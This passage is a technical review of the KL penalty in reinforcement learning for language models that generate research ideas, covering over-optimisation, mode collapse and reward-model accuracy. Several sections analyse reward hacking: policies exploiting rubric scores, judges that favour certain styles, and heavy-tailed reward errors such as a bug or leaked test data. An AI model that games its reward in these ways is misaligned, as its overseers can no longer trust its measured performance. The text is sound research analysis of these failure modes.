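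The search did not change the model's weights, so it needed no KL penalty. It sampled ideas from the original model, with a different prompt in each round. An idea that is very improbable given the first prompt may become fairly probable once the prompt contains several successful steps towards it. Guidance similarly made published ideas reachable in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but there it came from a model that already knew the answer rather than from experimental results.

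Comparing the search with reinforcement learning is not entirely fair. The search used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all much stronger than the 30B policy. Search is also meant to find one excellent idea, while reinforcement learning is meant to produce a high average. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving as the search went on, but the other two models levelled off early.

The most effective idea was not especially original. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 69.4% by removing two components of the standard algorithm and tuning the settings. Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, but they noticed that several ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months. The models could not search the literature, so they probably arrived at these ideas independently, which is impressive even though the ideas were no longer new.

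### The results side by side

If a paper does not name the reference model for a run with a penalty, we assume in the table that it was the model at the start of reinforcement learning, which is the usual choice.

| Study | Reward | β | Reference model | Outcome | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 4B | Rubric score | 0.001 | Starting model | 12.0% to 23.3% of requirements | Not measured |
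| Goel and colleagues, 4B | Rubric score | 0 | None | 12.0% to 29.7% of requirements | Not measured |
| Goel and colleagues, 30B | Rubric score | 0 | None | Experts preferred it 70.0% of the time | Not measured |
| Tong and colleagues | Wins under a citation-trained judge | 0.001 | Starting model | Won 81.5% (30B) and 76.5% (4B) against starting models | Not measured |
| Kale and colleagues | Predicted citation level | 0.01 | Imitation-trained model | Impact rate of 26.61% to 51.66% | Main measure was expected impact |
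| Si and colleagues, training | Experimental result | Unclear, probably 0 | Unclear | Higher average, no better maximum | Not measured, but variety fell |
| Si and colleagues, search | Experimental result | No training | None | 48.0% to 69.4% accuracy | Not measured |

The values of β are not directly comparable. Kale and colleagues' rewards run from 0 to 5, while a win rate runs from 0 to 1. GRPO's rescaling removes some of this difference, but then the strength of the penalty depends on how much the rewards vary within each group. Output length also matters, since a short abstract accumulates less divergence than a detailed plan.

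None of these results compares the novelty of research ideas at different values of β. A proper test would train the same model on the same reward with several values of β, including zero, and repeat each run. Experts who did not know which run an idea came from would then rate its novelty and its value separately. The test should compare runs at equal levels of true quality as well as after equal numbers of steps, because a policy with a weaker penalty may learn faster.

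Even this test could miss changes in very improbable ideas, which would be unlikely to appear among a few hundred samples. To detect such changes, researchers could use Wen and colleagues' method to measure how many bits of guidance each trained policy needs to reach a set of important papers published after its training data ends. If policies trained with a larger β consistently needed more bits than those trained with a smaller β, that would be direct evidence that the penalty makes good ideas harder to reach.

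## If the penalty is dropped, what still keeps a model on familiar ideas?

Developers now train many language models without a KL penalty, but removing it does not stop a model from producing familiar ideas. Si and colleagues probably trained their policy without the penalty, and it still ended up repeating two simple ideas. At least four other causes remain. A policy learns only from the ideas it generates, and maximising the average reward favours outputs that are already common. Training on a policy's own samples tends to keep it near its starting point, and human raters may prefer typical text. The penalty can also preserve variety, so removing it may make a policy more repetitive.

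### Which recipes still use the penalty?

The penalty is still standard in training on human preferences (RLHF). In his textbook chapter *Regularization*, Lambert describes KL divergence from a reference model as the most popular way to limit drift, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out. *GLM-5* (2026), an earlier relative of the GLM 5.3 model that Wen and colleagues tested, removed it from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Olmo 3* (2025) cites common practice and less restricted updates, and reports that the change caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped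 the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two processors.

Recipes for training agents that work through a computer's command line have also dropped the KL penalty. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) uses none. *Tmax* (2026) tried a small one, but Lambert, a co-author, reports that although it made training collapses less severe, it lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. He adds that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.

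Some recent recipes keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes it in the training objective and corrects the bias of the K3 estimator when samples come from an older policy, but also found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses the penalty to prevent damaged language, drifting formats and outputs that exploit the reward.

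Training a model to generate research ideas falls between these two kinds of training. An idea scored by a learned judge has the same weakness as an answer scored by a reward model, while an idea tested in an experiment is closer to a checkable answer. In practice, Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues kept small KL penalties, while Gu and colleagues used none.

Recipes without the penalty limit drift in other ways. GLM-5's training ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the program that generates text and the program that updates the model. Other recipes limit how much one update can change a token's probability. These limits compare the policy with a recent version of itself, not a fixed starting point, so they slow its drift but it could still drift far over thousands of updates.

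In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL term made GRPO collapse when rewards were rare, with errors rising during training. Those models started from scratch and had no reference model. The KL term measured divergence from the version of the model that had just produced the samples, so the result supports keeping each update small more than it supports staying near a reference model.

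GLM-5's recipe also ends with a stage that pulls the model back towards its earlier versions to recover skills lost during training. The reward for each token is the log of the ratio of its probability under the earlier version to its probability under the current one. On average, this reward equals the negative reverse KL divergence, so the stage resembles training on a KL penalty alone, with the model's own checkpoints as references. A developer may therefore drop the penalty from one stage and use something similar in another.

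### A policy learns only from what it writes

With or without a penalty, a rare idea may never appear among the samples used for training. If an idea has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. An even chance would take some 693,000 samples. The table compares this limit with the handicap that the KL penalty imposes, which is β times the idea's surprisal in nats.

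| Idea probability | Chance of appearing in 10,000 samples | Handicap at β = 0.001 | Handicap at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.009 | 0.46 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10^21 | 1 in 10^17 | 0.048 | 2.4 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 seriously hinders even ideas that the policy writes fairly often. At β = 0.001, the penalty is tiny for every idea likely to appear. Removing a penalty this weak would do little for the rarest ideas, because the policy would almost never write them anyway.

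Appearing once is usually not enough either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a policy must encounter when there is no KL penalty. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In each game, a player must use one of two tools to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest. The usual tool, here a key, normally works 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs the other tool, a hammer. After two failures with the key, the player has a better chance with the hammer.

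Reinforcement learning does not always strengthen the familiar choice. The team then trained the models with a version of GRPO. When the original games had shown the switch fairly often, training made the models less likely to switch too early and more likely to switch when they should. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the average probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching is premature, and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

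But none of 90 runs learned the switch when the original games showed it in at most one of 232 such decisions. Training also reduced the small probability the models had given the switch by between a quarter and a half. The key still worked in most games, so training kept raising its probability and lowering the hammer's.

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could therefore predict which runs would succeed by calculating, before training, how many groups should contain at least one attempt that used the hammer at the right moment and won. Half of the runs learned to switch when this number was about 35, compared with about one in ten when it was 10 and nine in ten when it was 80.

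The count also explains why "too rare to learn" depends on the training budget. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no shorter run had learned, almost exactly the number predicted. For the same number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones, because a second success in a group adds little.

As a rough illustration, suppose the threshold of 35 groups also held for research ideas. One pass through 4,000 papers with eight proposals each, as in Tong and colleagues' data, gives 4,000 groups, so a kind of idea would need a probability of about 1 in 900 per proposal to have an even chance of taking hold. The true figure for research ideas could be very different, because the largest of these models had only 85 million parameters and the threshold varied with the learning rate, the algorithm and model size.

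More encouragingly, the models learned a general habit of trying the other tool, and runs usually learned it for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so there rose by 93 percentage points. A policy might similarly learn to borrow methods from distant fields by succeeding at it in common cases, then do the same on a problem where it never had before. This would depend on how often the policy uses the general approach, which may be far more often than it writes any specific idea.

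### Can training go beyond the starting model?

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether training on checkable answers teaches models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their starting models solved more when allowed many attempts. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu and colleagues argued that models trained this way mostly stay within what the starting model can already produce. Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that models trained for much longer solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. They kept a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model, so their result does not support dropping the penalty altogether.

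The disagreement was prominent enough for a later paper, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), to ask in its subtitle whether the boundary shrinks, expands or does both. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another name for training on checkable answers.)

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit applies only when the reward is sparse, meaning it gives no credit for partial success. They trained models to write a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the full quotation, a model that already wrote it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that wrote it about 0.5% of the time never learned it, and neither did models first trained to avoid it.

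Clay and colleagues then tested rewards that give partial credit. For the quotation, the reward depended on how many edits would turn the model's text into the target. For a competition mathematics problem, a second language model gave credit for up to five correct intermediate results. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces.

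Both rewards depended on knowing the answer in advance, which is impossible for a new research idea. A laboratory can still give partial credit for progress on a measurable goal, such as a lower prediction error. But this helps only if the intermediate steps towards an unusual idea improve the measurement, so an approach that works only when complete would get no partial credit.

By late 2026, the evidence suggested that training is probably not strictly limited to the starting model's abilities. How far it can go seems to depend on how often the policy succeeds, how much partial credit it receives and how long training lasts. AI systems also solved several long-open mathematical problems in late 2026, so post-training does not rule out new results. But the developers have not published their training recipes, so we can learn little about the penalty from these proofs. Proofs are also easier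 to verify than most research proposals because a computer can check them.

### Maximising expected reward favours common outputs

Even an idea that the policy does write can lose out to a more common one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the objective itself. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and improves by following the exact gradient of its expected reward, without the randomness of sampling. For two outcomes A and B, the log-odds change at the rate

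p(A) · [ r(A) − average reward ] − p(B) · [ r(B) − average reward ],

where p is the policy's current probability for the outcome. Each outcome's advantage over the average is multiplied by its own probability, so a common outcome gets a larger push than a rare one that is equally good.

In the earlier example, idea A has a probability of 1/10 and a reward of 0.6, and idea B has a probability of 1/10,000 and a reward of 0.9. Everything else earns nothing. The average reward is about 0.06, so A's push is 0.054 and B's is 0.00008. A's push is more than 600 times as large, although B is the better idea. By the time outputs that earn nothing have fallen to 1% of the total, A has gone from being 1,000 times as likely as B to about 30,000 times as likely.

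Without a penalty, the best policy would write only B. In this idealised model, B eventually replaces A because A's advantage fades as the average reward approaches 0.6, but this takes many thousands of times longer than A's rise. A real run would stop long before then, with a policy that writes A almost every time. Setting β to zero therefore changes the theoretical optimum far more than the policy that training is likely to produce.

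Complete collapse is not inevitable when rewards are equal, contrary to the paper's claim. As the policy stops producing bad outcomes, the average reward approaches the shared reward of the good ones, and the update to each good outcome shrinks toward zero. Under the exact equation, the probabilities of two equally good ideas therefore diverge more and more slowly, and both ideas can survive, though the rarer one may have lost most of its share by then.

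Training may also favor research ideas that can be phrased in many natural ways, because each phrasing is another route to the same idea. In a small grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues rewarded two end points equally, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. GRPO reached both early in training and then settled on the one with 35 paths, despite an added reward for keeping its choices random.

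Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group, so common outcomes earn less per appearance. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must find as many valid hypotheses as possible for a set of observations. All runs included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each method found.

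| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The large gains with the penalty still in place suggest that the reward limited variety more than the penalty did. They also show that the penalty did not ensure good coverage. The team did not report a run without the penalty, so the table cannot show whether it helped or hurt.

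A similar change helped in molecule design, which is closer to real research. The modified reward produced 1,580 distinct molecules above a demanding score threshold, compared with 418 for a standard method using the same 10,000 evaluations. In these tasks, however, a program can recognise when two outputs are the same molecule or hypothesis, which is much easier than deciding whether two research proposals express the same idea.

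Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that, in GRPO, a penalty towards the reference model limits drift but does not stop the policy from settling on one type of high-scoring answer. They added a term that spreads probability over the good answers in each group and tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes. Average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. These gains are modest, but they show that preserving several approaches can make answers better as well as more varied.

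### Training on its own samples keeps a policy close to its start

A policy trained by reinforcement learning also tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call "RL's Razor". As Lambert describes their work, a new task usually has many high-reward solutions, and training on the policy's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Supervised training on someone else's answers doesn't favour these solutions and can move the model much further for the same performance.

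Their experiments varied whether the training text came from the policy itself and whether training also lowered the probability of bad answers. The source of the text explained the whole difference between the methods, and learning from bad answers had no noticeable effect. This makes sense, since a policy that learns from its own output mostly shifts probability among things it already writes.

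Suppose that, in the earlier example, ideas A and B both pass a test and everything else fails. A policy that always writes A diverges from the reference model by 2.30 nats, while one that always writes B diverges by 9.21. Both policies earn full reward, but a process that favours nearby solutions will usually end at A. If B earned more than A and the policy sampled it often enough, the reward could still move the policy towards B.

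Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on checkable answers with β set to zero. Over about a million attempts, the reward rose, while the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated. He considers this pattern healthy. The run shows that a policy trained without a penalty need not drift away indefinitely, but one run is weak evidence of how far most policies move.

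This closeness has benefits. In a navigation task that Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues changed the form of the directions after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. The same closeness may keep a research model on familiar ideas, but it also helps the model keep the knowledge needed to judge them. None of these experiments measured the novelty of ideas, so the effect on research proposals is still an inference.

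### Raters may prefer typical text

Even without the penalty, the reward itself may favor familiar ideas, because human raters may prefer text that feels familiar even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) and argue that it is a major cause of lost diversity in models trained on human preferences. If they are right, the cause is in the training data, and changing the algorithm would not remove it.

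The bias can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose that raters add a bonus of α for each nat of log probability that an answer has under the reference model:

reward = quality + α · log Q(y).

The target distribution then ranks answers by

quality − (α + β) · surprisal.

Setting β to zero still leaves a handicap of α times the surprisal. In the example, A has 6.91 nats less surprisal than B. If α were 0.05, A would gain 0.35 in reward relative to B, more than B's 0.3 advantage in quality, so the best policy would favor A even without the penalty.

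GLM-5's developers found that training only on responses written by models tends to produce recognisably "model-like" text, often verbose and formulaic, so they added expert human responses as examples of style. This finding is about writing style, and better style would not necessarily bring better ideas.

The same caution applies to typicality bias in research. Raters may favour familiar phrasing whether or not the idea itself is familiar. If so, rewriting proposals in neutral language, as Gu and colleagues did, should help. Rewriting would not remove a preference for familiar ideas. That preference may be partly reasonable, because scientists in Bao and colleagues' study mainly wanted to pursue hypotheses they thought likely to be true, and familiar ideas often have more evidence behind them.

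Rewards from experiments and proof checkers avoid this bias, because a measure such as prediction error doesn't depend on how fashionable an idea is. Dropping the penalty should therefore help unusual ideas more with these rewards than with rewards from people or from a judge trained on their choices.

### The penalty can preserve variety

Without a penalty, the optimum contains only the highest-scoring answers, which is a good reason to keep the penalty if the aim is a varied set of ideas. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps it for this reason and notes that researchers disagree about dropping it in reasoning tasks.

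Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They represent planning as finding a path through a network of points. For example, each point could be an arrangement of toy blocks, and each link a legal move. Most pairs of points have several valid paths between them, so a model can be perfectly accurate and still produce varied paths.

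They proved that, without a penalty, variety among valid next steps never increases on average, even after the policy has stopped making mistakes. This is because, when several steps are equally good, the policy reinforces whichever one it samples by chance, which makes that step more likely to be sampled again. This result goes further than the exact equation of Sinha and colleagues, which does not include random sampling.

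The proof covers a simple algorithm that rewards every success. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group in which every attempt succeeds doesn't change the policy. This kind of drift should therefore stop once the policy always succeeds, though much of the variety may already be gone by then.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory with a very small language model on a network of 100 points. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling until it found only one for each pair. As variety disappeared, accuracy on new pairs also began to fall. With the penalty, the model kept much more of its variety but made more mistakes in training, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

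They call the penalty "double-edged" for valid steps that the starting model rarely takes, because it keeps the probability of such a step from either shrinking towards zero or growing very large. Suppose that the starting model chooses a common valid step 9.9% of the time, a rare valid step 0.1% of the time and an invalid step 90% of the time, and that a valid step earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the target distribution gives the common step 93.3%, the rare step 0.9% and the invalid step 5.7%. The rare step becomes about nine times as likely, and its ratio to the common step stays the same, but some errors remain. Without the penalty, the errors would disappear, but the rare step might too.

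This trade-off may explain why studies of the penalty disagree. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is capable, because such a model has useful variety to preserve, and holds back learning when the starting model is weak. Goel and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model fits the second case, since it started out weak and learned more without the penalty.

The penalty does not reliably keep large language models' output varied, as GX-Chen and colleagues' collapsed runs and the HypoSpace results show, but it may still be better than no penalty.

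A penalty could even be useful for a good idea that is too rare to appear often in training. The models in the key-and-hammer experiments had no penalty, and training made their rare but correct choice even rarer. A penalty would have countered that decline and kept the choice available for a longer run or a better reward to reinforce. It could not have taught the models to make the choice, since it only rewards what the reference model already does.

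## What does the penalty protect against when the reward is a judgement of research?

The penalty mainly protects against over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. A reward model trained on expert judgements of research is vulnerable to this because those judgements are scarce, noisy and usually made before anyone has tried the idea. A policy that writes thousands of proposals is likely to find features that the reward model overrates. The penalty limits how far the policy can shift toward those features, but it also discourages good unfamiliar ideas in the same way.

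### The rise and fall of true quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

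They described the true gain in terms of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

- Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: gain = d · (a − b · d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the methods. Both curves rise to a peak, then fall. For reinforcement learning, if a were three times b, true quality would peak at a divergence of 55 nats and return to its starting level at 403 nats.

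Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length had stopped improving them. Random error alone does not explain the fall, because if the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, part of every measured gain is real and true quality keeps rising.

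The KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given divergence, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, while the measured reward was higher with it. The penalty only made training level off sooner, which Gao and colleagues call "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their experiment also omits the mismatch between the labels and what people want. That mismatch is probably a larger problem for research ideas than for everyday requests.

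### What has changed since 2022

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Later work also relates the safe amount of divergence to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

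√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Beyond about log M nats, further divergence brings over-optimisation instead of real gains. Doubling the data therefore extends the safe range by only 0.69 nats. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak true score followed the predicted curve closely. They chose among sampled answers or reweighted them and did not train a policy, and they have yet to test the law with human preferences.

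For research ideas, the law gives a rough warning rather than usable limits, because its proof assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to the quality of another, while real reward models generalise between related ideas. Under the law, the 19,670 pairs used to train Xin and colleagues' reward model would support about 10 nats of divergence, and the 720,000 pairs used to train Tong and colleagues' judge would support about 13. A policy that always proposed the median recent paper's idea could need up to 48.5 nats, based on measurements of Fable 5.1, and supporting that much divergence would take about 10^21 comparisons.

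Recent training experiments conflict with the finding that the penalty only stops training early. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces with a reward that only partly verifies whether an action was right. Training rewards were similar with and without a small penalty, but performance on separate evaluations deteriorated without it. A proposal's quality is also only partly verifiable, so this result may be more relevant to research ideas than the mathematics runs that stayed stable without a penalty.

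The penalty can also prevent nearly all the improvement that training was meant to produce. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), training a model to satisfy explicit constraints made its answers worse in other respects. A penalty with β = 0.05 restored their quality to the original level, but with it the constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

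According to *ARMOR* (2026), the penalty does little to stop a policy from collapsing onto a few shortcuts that are already likely under the reference model, because reverse KL barely penalises dropping other things the reference model would write. A stock proposal that a judge overrates would be one such shortcut.

### How well do reward models judge research ideas?

As of late 2026, the best evaluators rank pairs of ideas clearly better than chance but often fail to pick the best of several. Xin and colleagues tested evaluators on the review-based and citation-based pairs described earlier, on groups of four ideas, and on a smaller set in which experts chose between human-written and machine-written ideas.

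| Evaluator | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Best of four, by review | Human or machine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 50.4% | 47.3% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 58.0% | 58.8% | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B as a judge | 62.8% | 57.6% | 32.1% | 81.0% |
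| Xin and colleagues' better model | 67.8% | 72.4% | 41.4% | 98.0% |

Tong and colleagues' judge had the best earlier result on citation pairs but did little better than guessing on reviews. It also usually chose the machine-written idea when experts preferred the human one. A policy trained on such a judge could raise its reward by writing in a style that experts do not value.

The noise formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a measured gain in training is real. If scores and true quality follow bell curves, the share is about 28% at an accuracy of 67.8% on random pairs, and about 15% at 62.8%. Xin and colleagues left out pairs with close review scores, which raises their measured accuracy above what it would be on random pairs, though errors in the reviews lower it. The calculation also leaves out the more damaging errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

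The reward's accuracy among the best ideas probably matters most, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation depends more on the reward's accuracy among high-quality answers than on its average error. Most evaluators in Xin and colleagues' study could separate very weak submissions from ordinary rejected ones but struggled to distinguish between the better ideas. The new model separated them more clearly, yet picked the best of four only about 41% of the time.

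Existing evaluators are also poor at recognising old ideas. Xin and colleagues gave four of them 50 ideas from papers that had already appeared. The evaluators called between 42% and 100% of these ideas novel. The one that called them all novel had retrieved the original paper in 80% of cases. Xin and colleagues reported no result on this test for their own model.

Their model did help with light optimisation. When it chose one of seven machine-written ideas, experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of cases without a tie, though this difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the best of seven moves the distribution only about 1.1 nats in KL divergence from the original. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, and Xin and colleagues did not use their model to train a policy.

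### The dilemma about unfamiliar ideas

The case for the penalty and the complaint about it concern partly the same ideas. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A reward model is least reliable on ideas unlike its training examples.
2. Ideas unlike its training examples are often ones that the reference model finds improbable.
3. The KL penalty holds the policy back from ideas that the reference model finds improbable.
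4. Some good ideas that nobody has yet recognised are among those improbable ideas.
5. The penalty therefore holds the policy back both where reward errors are most likely and where unrecognised good ideas may lie.

Premise 1, that unfamiliar ideas get the least reliable scores, fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of why true quality falls. But a reward model can be unreliable on familiar ideas too. Xin and colleagues' model ranked about a third of the review pairs in the wrong order, even though it was trained on earlier submissions to the same conferences. Keeping ideas close to known work would not remove these errors.

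Premise 2's link between unfamiliar and improbable depends on where the reward model's training examples came from. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) assumes that they are the reference model's answers. If they are, divergence from the reference model is a sensible warning sign.

Reward models for research often learn from other sources. Of Xin and colleagues' 19,670 training pairs, 14,184 came from human-written papers. An idea much like those papers may be familiar to the reward model although the reference model would hardly ever write it. Conversely, a cliché that the reference model writes constantly may be unfamiliar to a judge trained only on papers. The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

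| | Familiar to the reward model | Unfamiliar to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Probable under the reference model | Small handicap, fairly reliable score | Small handicap, unreliable score |
| Improbable under the reference model | Large handicap, fairly reliable score | Large handicap, unreliable score |

The dilemma applies in full only to ideas that are both improbable and unfamiliar. The penalty is mostly a drawback for improbable ideas that the reward model can judge well, and it gives little protection against probable ideas that the reward model judges badly. *GARDO* similarly argues that, for image generators, the penalty should apply only where the measured and true rewards disagree.

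Premise 3, that the penalty restrains improbable ideas, holds relative to a ranking by reward, but how much it restrains them depends on β. At β = 0.001, the penalty barely restrains even very rare ideas, but it also offers little protection if the reward model overrates one of them by 0.3.

Premise 4, that unrecognised good ideas are among the improbable ones, is plausible but hard to test, since studies of surprising papers cover only published ideas. Even if it is true, the policy needs a reward that can identify these good ideas, which is difficult because they are unfamiliar. Removing the penalty lets the policy move towards improbable ideas but doesn't give it a better way to choose among them.

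Developers can partly ease this dilemma because they choose the reward model's training examples. Better coverage of unusual ideas in those examples, including bad ideas, would reduce the need for the penalty without making the ideas any more probable under the reference model.

### A freer policy can become more conventional

If the reward is higher for consensus views or fashionable topics, a weaker penalty can make the policy more conventional. In the earlier example, the reference model writes idea A 1,000 times as often as idea B. Suppose B is better, but the grader gives fashionable A a reward of 0.8 and B only 0.7. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes A about 2,700 times as often as B. At β = 0.01, it writes A about 22 million times as often. The reference model contributes a factor of 1,000 in both cases, and the grader's mistake multiplies this by about 2.7 in the first case and 22,000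 in the second.

Citations are a likely source of such mistakes. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect biases in peer review, citations and expert judgements. Their citation test compares papers on closely related topics from the same three months, so a paper doesn't score higher just because its field is popular. But the papers were at most about eighteen months old, and very surprising work tends to gain few citations early on, so the test may score some of it as weak.

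One of their examples ranks four ideas for training language models to reason. The top one, with 503 citations, is a simple, reproducible version of a training method that had already shown promise. It also omits the KL penalty. The last, with seven citations, gives very small models a memory of past successes and failures to encourage exploration. The ranking may well reflect which paper was more useful to other researchers, but it is weak evidence of which idea was more novel.

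Reviewers and language models may also reward how a proposal is written. Xin and colleagues found that most evaluators judged significance better than other qualities, and suggest that the contribution of a significant idea is often promoted in noticeable language. A policy could learn to use that language without producing more significant ideas.

Rubrics have a related problem, because they often reward a proposal for including expected content. In the rubrics studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requirements to include something carried 90.2% of the weight. Training raised the share of these requirements that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of requirements to avoid something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, although the study does not establish that the rubrics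 caused this.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the effect of how requirements are combined. A policy trained on a weighted sum could make up for missing a critical requirement by meeting several easy ones. Its medical answers covered more of the rubric than the untrained model's but were less appropriate. Changing only how the scores were combined changed this result. In scientific tasks, the wording of the requirements also mattered.

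A research policy trained this way might add every expected baseline, dataset and ablation to a conventional proposal. Goel and colleagues trained a policy without a penalty, and the superfluous details in its later plans may be an example. A KL penalty might have slowed this drift, but the rubric would still not have rewarded originality.

### When rare errors are enormous

Even a strict limit on divergence can fail if a few outputs receive huge undeserved rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true value and an error, and analyses the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

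For example, suppose that under the reference model the probability of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs, and errors above 100,000 once in ten billion. A policy can raise the total probability of the outputs beyond either threshold to 10/t:

| Error threshold | Reference probability | Policy probability | Minimum contribution to expected reward | KL divergence |
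|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 | 0.082 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in ten billion | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0013 nats |

The more extreme the errors, the less divergence the policy needs for the same measured gain. The expected reward can grow without bound while the divergence approaches zero. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence that small barely changes its average, so the policy is essentially no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

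The result requires rewards that are unbounded, or at least can become extremely large, so it does not apply to rubric scores or win rates, which cannot exceed 1. Rewards based on experiments may be more vulnerable. Under Si and colleagues' reward of one divided by the prediction error, a program whose recorded error fell to 0.01 because of a bug or leaked test data would receive a reward of 100, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary programs. GRPO's rescaling would limit how much such a reward could affect any one update.

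Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for token sequences with very high rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

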